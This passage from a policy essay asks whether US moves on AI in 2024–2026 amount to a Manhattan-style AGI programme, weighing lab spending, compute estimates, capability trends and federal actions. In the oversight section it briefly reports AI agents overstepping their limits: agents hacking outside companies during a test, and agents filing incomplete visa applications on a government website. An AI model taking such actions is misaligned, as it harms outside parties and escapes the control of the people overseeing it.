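Following only the largest training runs also leaves out a growing part of the work. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to solve problems and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. OpenAI used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than in the one for the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, attributes this partly to OpenAI not having worked out how to scale up post-training productively, and to market pressure not to spend more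 time on it. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Someone who looked only at the largest training runs might have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI was slowing down.

### Capability trends

Progress can also be measured by what models can do, rather than by loss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the most recent years. Fist, Khan and colleagues use the same seven-month doubling time for software development in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and give five months for cybersecurity.

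These measurements have limits. A model that succeeds half the time on a day-long task cannot yet replace an employee who nearly always succeeds. METR also needs tasks it can score consistently, and much real work can't be scored that way. Once a model can do nearly everything in the test set, METR can no longer reliably measure how much it has improved.

Past trends don't show how much a sudden increase in spending would speed up AI progress. Capital spending by the four biggest American data-centre owners rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which it doubles about every 14 months. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, it quadruples in the same period. This doesn't show that doubling the money quadruples task length, because in those 14 months researchers also found better training methods and chips became cheaper to use. A state that doubled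 spending overnight would get the extra computers without the 14 months of new ideas.

Frontier labs could partly separate the causes of progress, such as better data, better algorithms and bigger models, because they know what they changed between one model and the next. Fist and colleagues say that people outside the labs have a poor understanding of how much each cause contributes. A government that wanted a good estimate of how inputs translate into progress would have to get it from the labs.

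### Spending, and the share of GDP

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles what the four companies told investors about their 2026 capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and the chips in them.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
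| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year today. The four companies plan to spend about six times that in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a rate at which they would spend $122 billion in under eight weeks.

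That comparison overstates what the companies spend on AGI, because much of the money has little to do with it. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total in the third quarter. Cloud customers use many of the chips for ordinary business. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

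The labs use some of their share to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, about $5.9 billion of $8.95 billion, went on training, research and internal use. The estimate is based on accounts Anthropic had to publish that year before selling shares to the public.

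These fractions allow a rough correction. Half of $730 billion is $365 billion, and two-thirds of that is about $243 billion. If a quarter of the original sum isn't for AI, roughly $180 billion remains, which is still more than $122 billion.

Adding up the labs' own bills gives a smaller number. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic would spend about $18 billion if it spent only as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Two-thirds of the combined total is about $45 billion. This estimate leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. It also counts chips differently, because a cloud company records a chip's full price when buying it, while a lab that rents the chip pays over several years.

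Frontier AI research therefore probably costs between a third and twice the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project did. The estimate is crude, and rival companies each spend only part of the total. But it still undermines the test that Levin and Maas proposed in 2020, when they described a sprint as ten to a hundred times larger than existing projects and so effectively beyond the private sector's means. Ten times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $500 billion, which is less than four companies combined are already spending. A hundred times is $5 trillion, about a sixth of American GDP, which no government is likely to spend in peacetime.

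An outsider could easily mistake an extra $122 billion a year in data-centre spending for ordinary growth at Amazon. It would raise the four companies' total spending by only about a sixth. With a λ of 0.5, the middle value in the earlier illustration, that increase would shorten a ten-year path by about nine months.

### Whether private money will run out

The companies can't increase their spending at this rate for ever. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together were $45 billion short in the third quarter and that the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

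They can still borrow or sell shares. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* uses Anthropic's expansion as a case study and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment and power could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment as among the most credible reasons they might not, along with strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as heavy automation of research.

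If investors lost patience, state money could matter more than it does now. But a government that replaced private funding would mainly be preventing a slowdown rather than speeding up progress, and it would have an obvious economic motive for doing so.

### Capital, and how long it takes to arrive

Levin and Maas thought a sprint would be more feasible if progress depended on equipment rather than on scientists. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. More than half of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, presumably for computing, which a government could also buy.

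Compute is harder to buy quickly. Anthropic told investors that customers want more than its compute can provide, and it links its recent rise in revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less.

Other buyers have also booked much of what the industry will produce. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports, and must pay much of that even if it doesn't use what it ordered. A government that joined the queue would push up prices and wait a year or more. To move faster, it would have to take chips or delivery slots from companies that had already ordered them. Those companies would notice and would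 have to explain the shortfall to their customers.

### Parallel work

Most of the compute that labs spend on research goes to finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas, and unreleased models among the uses of this compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. A large budget is probably useful for the rest, since a lab with more computers can run more small experiments at the same time.

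The five leading labs also work in parallel, but they all train large neural networks on huge amounts of data, so their attempts are not independent in the sense that mattered for uranium and plutonium. If LeCun is right about language models, his objection applies to all five labs.

Denain and Wu conclude that if most of the cost is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. A state that was behind in a race might therefore gain more from espionage, or from recruiting a few well-informed researchers, than from matching its rival's budget.

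### Feedback, and AI that does AI research

A small experiment can finish in hours or days, but labs also need to know whether an idea still works at full scale. Berg and Ho point out that companies do intermediate-sized training runs to reduce the risk of an expensive failure, and that these take time. They say this is likely part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Spending more money can't shorten this sequence of runs much.

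AI that can do research might shorten the research cycle. Fist and colleagues conclude that empirical evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much automation would accelerate AI capabilities. Part of the uncertainty is about computing power, because a lab still needs computers to run its experiments, even if an automated researcher can think of a thousand of them overnight.

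Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), for how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and compute, and that AI multiplies the labour by *m* while the compute stays the same. A standard formula for the resulting speed-up is

*speed-up = (½ × m^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of *m*. The values in the table are illustrations.

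| σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 (labour replaces compute well) | 4.3 | 266 |

A thousand times as much research labour only doubles the pace if σ is 0.5, but if σ is 2 it produces centuries of progress in a year, at least until something else runs short. Research uses a lot of compute for experiments, which is a reason to suspect that σ is low. But good automated researchers might choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, and existing data on human researchers may be a poor guide to whether they would.

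If σ is low, chips would limit research, which favours a government with a lot of money because it can order more of them. If σ is high, the first lab to automate its research could pull ahead on the computers it already has. A state programme would then depend on getting control of that lab, or at least its model, and extra money would matter much less.

AI companies hold much of the best evidence on whether money can buy faster progress. Fist and colleagues want them to publish how well their models can automate particular research tasks and how far they have automated their own research. Most of what the public now learns about either comes from voluntary statements by companies with products to sell, so an encouraging automation figure from a company should count for less than the same figure from an independent test.

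### How large a national training run could be

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run at the time. They assumed that the US government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI compute, and spend about the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

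They reached the number in two ways, one of which starts with money. They assumed three years of spending at the peak level of NASA's whole budget, which was around 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year today. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. They also assumed that the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a number format that doubles the speed of the arithmetic. The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

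For the other estimate, based on chips, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the United States would keep its share of the world's AI compute. The country would then have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2027. Running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Power was the obvious worry, particularly if all the chips were in one place. Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average electricity use of 5.7 gigawatts. They noted that companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and that the government could direct equipment and electricity to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. They estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared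 with the cost of the chips.

The power estimate may be too low. In 2025 servers, 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho estimate 7.4 gigawatts, partly because they assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year, which is reasonable. They also assume 40% utilisation. If this means that the chips draw only 40% of their full power, it is doubtful, because a chip doing 40% of its theoretical arithmetic can still draw most of its full power.

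The project couldn't use all of the country's chips on one model full-time either. A 100-day run would take about 27% of a year's compute. If the project followed OpenAI's 2024 pattern and used only a tenth of its compute for final runs, the largest run would shrink to about 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP. That would still be more than 250 times the compute used to train Grok 3, so this objection weakens the estimate but doesn't overturn it. Berg and Ho themselves note that a war over Taiwan might start the project and also cut off its chips, and that a sudden surge in demand would raise prices.

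They estimate that a national project would reach this scale about two years earlier than the existing trend would. About one of those years would come just from combining the compute that companies already own, which would give the largest project four or five times as much without new money.

The growth in private spending since then has made consolidation even more important. Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, about what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Some of their spending goes on buildings and on data centres abroad, but money is still no longer the hardest assumption in the estimate to meet. A government could add the power to make competitors hand over their chips, which would force them to break contracts with paying customers. If a state did start to sprint, outsiders would be more likely to notice those broken contracts than the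 extra spending.

A training run of this size would be larger than any company could manage at the same date. It wouldn't necessarily produce AGI, and getting the compute two years early would bring progress forward by two years only if compute is the limiting factor.

### What the labs' behaviour reveals

Levin and Maas's remaining signal includes a sudden, large increase in labs' funding. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This was about 80 times what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and would have been a very strong signal by the standards of 2020.

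But Anthropic's sales explain most of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. A company in that position would want more computers even if its executives thought AGI was impossible.

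Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while its revenue in the spring was running at about $46 billion a year. The deals make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow much larger, which is some evidence of what its managers believe about AI, though not necessarily about AGI.

Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as payment for cloud services. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. An analyst who treated the investments and the cloud contracts as separate signs of confidence would count some of the same money twice.

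The big data-centre owners talk about their spending in commercial terms too. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's presentations of their third-quarter results. Amazon's chief executive talked about cloud revenue growing by more than 40% a year. Executives tell investors what investors want to hear, so this is weak evidence about their private views, but it shows that they can justify the spending without appealing to AGI.

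A lab that had secretly begun a sprint for a government would shift compute spending from serving customers to research, but the same shift can have an ordinary cause. The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went on serving customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Over the same period, its revenue rose fourteenfold, its serving costs only a little more than doubled, and it was investing heavily in its next models.

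Labs have also become much more secretive about their methods. Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Companies now release little such detail, partly because it helps competitors who have not paid for the experiments. Some also worry about helping China. Fist and colleagues doubt that the most general findings are worth hiding, because the leading American and Chinese labs probably know them already.

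This makes silence a much weaker signal than it was for Flerov in 1942. Fission research had hardly any commercial value, whereas AI research began to disappear from public view just as it became commercially valuable. A state that now imposed secrecy on the labs would find that they had already imposed most of it themselves.

Models that companies use internally but don't sell are harder for outsiders to assess. A lab may hold a model back because it hasn't finished testing it, wants to use it to build the next one first, or finds it too expensive to run. Meta told investors that its Muse model was very compute-intensive to run, and that it expected to make the model more than ten times cheaper within a year. When a lab is short of chips, running such a model for outsiders also leaves fewer chips for its own researchers. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the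 AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report certain risks or incidents involving internal models, so some legislators evidently think the gap between internal and public models matters.

Anthropic's share sale is modest evidence against a secret programme there. A company preparing to move entirely into a classified project would have little reason to publish a 335-page prospectus and take on thousands of shareholders who expect regular accounts. The sale doesn't rule out secret work, since listed defence companies routinely do classified work and the prospectus doesn't give the exact split of compute between training, research and customers. A lab's behaviour would be much harder to explain commercially if it cut off profitable customers, kept buying chips and stopped telling its investors what the chips were for.

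## The record of the United States government

A lab's behaviour usually has a commercial explanation, so anyone looking for signs of a state programme also has to look at what the government does. Between November 2024 and early December 2026, American officials compared AI with the Manhattan Project, bought AI systems, asked labs to accept oversight and sometimes tried to tell companies what to do. Only the last is the kind of state direction that built the bomb. Governments also talk about, buy and inspect aircraft without planning to take over their manufacturers.

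### Calls for a programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most explicit call for a state AGI programme, though it had no power to start one. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the commission monitors the trade relationship with China and reports to Congress on what it means for national security. The commission made 32 recommendations that year, and MeriTalk reported that the AGI programme was at the top of the list.

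The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give the project a "DX" rating. According to *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024), this rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that determines whose orders a supplier must fill first. Despite the proposal's name, private contractors would carry out the programme, and the commission did not ask for it to be secret.

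Critics immediately attacked the recommendation. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence about China "threadbare". Even a well-argued recommendation would be weak evidence of American intentions, because Congress can ignore its advisers and has not publicly created such a programme.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has a budget, so his phrase "Manhattan Project 2", which Gibbons quotes, deserves a little more attention. But he also had an institutional reason to use it. The Department of Energy and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, so its officials could be expected to compare any large new effort with the department's most famous success.

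### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump made the comparison in an order he signed on 24 November 2025, nine months after Wright's remark. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order tells the energy secretary to set up a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department will use it to train models on scientific data and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors. He had until 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

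AGI does not appear in the order. Trump did promise a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so faster progress in AI is one of the hopes, but nearly all the tasks in the order involve applying AI to other sciences. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That schedule is much slower than the bomb project's, and officials could argue for years about whether they had met the goal.

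The order sets no budget and makes the work depend on funding from Congress. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) puts the compute that AI developers have committed to the mission at $2.4 billion. That is about 2% of the annual cost of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The four largest data-centre owners together plan to spend as much in little more than a day. AI developers are supplying this compute to the government, whereas the wartime government paid the companies it worked with.

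The department is acquiring more hardware of its own. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia θα κατασκευάσει υπερυπολογιστές Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης για τις ΗΠΑ*, Nvidia agreed to build seven supercomputers for the department, the largest with 100,000 of the company's Blackwell chips, to help maintain nuclear weapons and study energy sources such as fusion. If each Blackwell does the work of two or three H100s, the largest machine would have about 1% of the computing power of the national project Berg and Ho imagine. This is a lot for a scientific laboratory, but it would not put the government ahead of the companies.

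Parts of the mission could still be secret. The order requires the platform to follow classification rules and brings in national security sites alongside universities and businesses. A classified project could run on the same computers as a fusion study, and outsiders would know only that the computers existed. The public evidence shows a science programme with a famous name, but it would look much the same if the programme contained a small secret project.

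### Oversight by agreement

Government attention to the labs increased after a series of accidents. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies during a test, and over 1,300 frontier lab employees later signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

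Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced deadlines for the promises, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. By that date each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

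None of this resembles the Manhattan Project, whose managers tried to keep outsiders away. A government preparing a secret programme would have some reason to keep independent auditors out of the labs, so the accord is evidence against such a programme. The evidence is weak because the auditors will check how models behave and may never learn what a lab does for a classified customer.

The June 2026 order on pre-release access to models is harder to classify as oversight or direction. Officials who can only look at a model early are overseeing the lab. They begin to direct it when they can also delay the model, demand changes or keep it for their own use. Suspending a model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, keeps it from customers and costs the developer money. A suspension would look like part of a crash programme only if the state then used the model itself or took over the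 computers that had been running it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who heads all the American intelligence agencies, leads the group. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

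Clayton has so far mostly sounded like a regulator, though having the country's intelligence chief in charge might well alarm someone looking for a new Manhattan Project. He is a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In an interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), he said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". He was considering making AI companies report incidents, and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's early message to the labs was that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

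Clayton also said in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He is describing a race, but that view is compatible with either a crash programme or leaving the companies alone, which Trump's advisers have usually said would keep America ahead.

The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due in early February 2027. Clayton's group, whose task is to write a report, is more like Roosevelt's uranium committee than like Groves, who had an army budget and the power to place orders for factories. The uranium committee was a poor guide to what would happen next.

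The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, and advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It is also meant to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI. The task force gives Washington a better view of the industry but does not build models.

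### When officials put pressure on companies

The Pentagon came closer to giving orders in its dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to compel the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain, which could cut it off from defence contractors as well as the Pentagon.

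On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against both measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a different law while it considered that case. Both rulings were interim, so they did not settle how much control the Pentagon can demand over a lab.

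The dispute is evidence both for and against a crash programme. Officials threatened to compel Anthropic, a leading lab, and gave it only days to comply. But they wanted fewer restrictions on models that Anthropic had already built, and they said nothing about building AGI. A state trying to combine the best labs in one project would also have little reason to drive one of them out of government work. By September Anthropic was signing the White House Accord alongside its competitors.

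In November the administration took an interest in who ran Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. According to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*, one person who described the talks said that officials could have forced Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits.

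A Pentagon official said these conversations "never happened", according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. Even if the talks took place, they may not have mattered much. The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reports that it was unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Vance, and that a person familiar with the thinking of Nvidia's board said its members did not see the talks as a threat.

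The undisputed part is more informative, because it shows that the president influenced the choice of chief executive at the most important AI supplier without invoking any legal power. Trump said he had spoken to the board himself, and Nvidia's own statement mentioned input from senior levels of the government. But nobody has reported that he asked Nvidia for anything connected with AGI, and he seems to have worried at least as much about the stock market.

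Trump had intervened in the chip industry before. In August 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, having first asked for 20%. The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry* (2025) also recounts that he called for Intel to dismiss its chief executive. Later that month the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. These are strong interventions, but they fit better with a president who likes making deals than with a government racing China to AGI, which would hardly want to sell China AI chips for a share of the revenue.

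### Powers the government already has

The government could do much more under existing law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. These orders are rated either DX or DO, with DX the higher rating. Suppose a factory makes 100 servers a month and has promised them all to a cloud company. If the Pentagon places a DX order for 60 and a DO order for 30, the cloud company gets only 10.

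This power is well suited to buying chips but less suited to directing research, because the rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could therefore demand early delivery of a product a lab already sells, but it would have a weaker case for making the lab train a new kind of model. The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a plan the government has approved. Labs might pool their computers under such a plan, as Berg and Ho's scenario requires.

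Another part of the Act lets the government collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require reports on training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, but the legal power remains. A government that wanted to find out quietly which labs were close to building AGI could start by using it.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president take over a company. The original version allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Nationalising the labs outright would probably need a new law too, and a public debate in Congress would be easy to notice.

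Export controls may be more powerful than they sound. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled product or technical information abroad, and sharing controlled information with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. If officials applied this rule to training methods or model parameters, a lab might have to keep many of its own researchers away from their work until it had licences for them. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said export controls would have given Washington more leverage over Nvidia than the Defense Production Act, according to the Free Press Journal.

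In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most capable models' parameters, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commission that advises Congress and had proposed the AGI programme suggested combining several export-control and sanctions offices in one agency to strengthen enforcement, because China keeps evading the rules. Such an agency could make it harder for China to buy chips, but it would not develop AI itself.

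The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government hide inventions it does not own. When a defence agency is worried about a patent application, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The orders last up to a year, but officials can renew them, and around 6,000 have been in force at a time in recent years. An inventor who disobeys risks prison. However, the system depends on people applying for patents, so the patent office has nothing to review when a lab protects its training methods as trade secrets, as most labs do.

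The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest, making all information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a judge used this rule to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

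The born-secret rule for nuclear information has no equivalent for AI. It could cover a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon, but not a better way to train the model. If Congress extended the rule to advanced AI research, that would be a very strong signal of a secret state programme, since few ordinary regulatory aims would call for such secrecy.

Ordinary classification is more limited. Under the 2009 executive order that governs it, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had somebody produce it. This excludes a lab's private research but can include its work under a government contract. The easiest legal route to a secret AGI programme is therefore a contract that the lab signs willingly. It would need no new law, and the public might never hear of it.

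### The steps against the five features

The table sets the main steps beside the features of a Manhattan-style programme. The entries are judgements based on the public record.

| Step | Kind | State direction | Funding | Urgency | Secrecy | AGI as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, November 2024 | Rhetoric | Proposed | No sum named | Proposed | None | Yes |
| "Manhattan Project 2", February 2025 | Rhetoric | None | None | In words only | None | Unclear |
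| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Procurement and research | Over federal laboratories | Small beside the labs' budgets | Weak: a ten-year aim | Possible in parts | No |
| Anthropic dispute, from early 2026 | Procurement, then attempted direction | Attempted; a court blocked part of it | Up to $200 million | High | Some classified use | No |
| Pre-release access order, June 2026 | Oversight | Limited | Not a funding measure | Limited | Models not yet public | No |
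| White House Accord, September 2026 | Oversight | Voluntary | None from the state | Moderate: deadlines within months | None | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Oversight | Advice so far | Not a funding body | Moderate | Partly, given its leader | Unclear |
| Pressure over Nvidia, November 2026 | Direction | Strong but informal | None | High | Private talks | No |

Only the commission clearly wanted AGI, and it had no power to act. The officials who put the most pressure on companies were arguing about contract terms and a chief executive. A programme would need all the features in the same project, as the Manhattan Project had under one general, so finding one feature in each row does not show that a programme already exists.

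### Preparation for a programme, or ordinary policy

Taken in order, the steps can look like moves toward a state programme. Advisers proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, a cabinet member adopted the phrase, and the president used it in an order. Officials then threatened to compel one lab and gave the intelligence chief responsibility for AI policy. The timing also fits Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 and 2027. On this reading, the lack of major funding doesn't show that no programme is coming, because the bomb project's record in the summer of 1941 would also have shown little more than small research contracts.

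The other reading is that the government has treated AI as governments normally treat an important industry. It has supported data centres, bought products, reacted to accidents and bargained with companies over exports. These steps also lack a common purpose. The same administration tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work and then invited it to the White House, and it treats Chinese AI as a threat while taking a share of chip sales to China. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times, although a president can dismiss the danger and still want to be first.

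The second reading explains the public record better. Almost every step has an obvious ordinary cause (the July hacking incident prompted the accord, for example), and a secret programme would not have made most of them much more likely. The strongest evidence for the first reading is that officials considered compelling a lab at all, but even then they were trying to get better terms as a customer.

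Ordinary oversight can make a later programme easier, even if nobody building the system intends it to, so the choice between the readings matters less than it seems. Federal officials now know the labs' managers and, if Clayton gets his way, will receive regular reports on what the labs' models do. A future president who wanted a crash programme would start with more information and better contacts than Roosevelt had in 1939.

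Clayton's report may help distinguish the two readings. A recommendation for mandatory incident reports would fit both. A DX rating for AI chips, security clearances for large numbers of lab employees, or federal money for a frontier training run would be much harder to explain as regulation. If only a short version is published and the rest is classified, outsiders will learn less, but that would be normal for a document from the director of national intelligence.

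### What secret budgets could hide

This record includes only what the government has chosen to reveal. The United States has kept very large projects secret in peacetime. It founded the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and did not admit that the agency existed until 1992. The Pentagon can also restrict its most sensitive programmes so that only a few senior members of Congress are told about them.

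Published totals put a rough limit on how much spending the government could hide. American intelligence spending, including military intelligence, was about $106 billion in the 2024 budget year. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost about $122 billion a year, more than that entire sum. The Pentagon has other classified funds and a far larger total budget, but diverting that much from them would leave gaps in well-known programmes, and members of Congress would ask where the money had gone.

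A smaller effort would fit within the intelligence budget. Ten per cent of that budget is nearly $11 billion, close to what Anthropic would spend on compute for research and internal use in 2026 if the second half of the year matched the first. Hiding that much in the accounts would be difficult but conceivable. The money would equip a secret lab about as well as one leading company, far short of the tenfold or hundredfold increase Levin and Maas had in mind. The lab would also have to recruit people whom the companies pay extremely well.

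A state could avoid most of the cost of a secret programme by using labs that investors and customers already fund. It might pay a company a few hundred million dollars for classified work, receive its best models before anyone else, and have a say in what it trains next. The company would still pay for nearly all the computers itself. The federal budget would show almost nothing, and the company's accounts might show only one more defence contract. Published budgets can therefore be evidence against the existence of a secret government lab on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but they are nearly useless for detecting secret state direction of a private lab.

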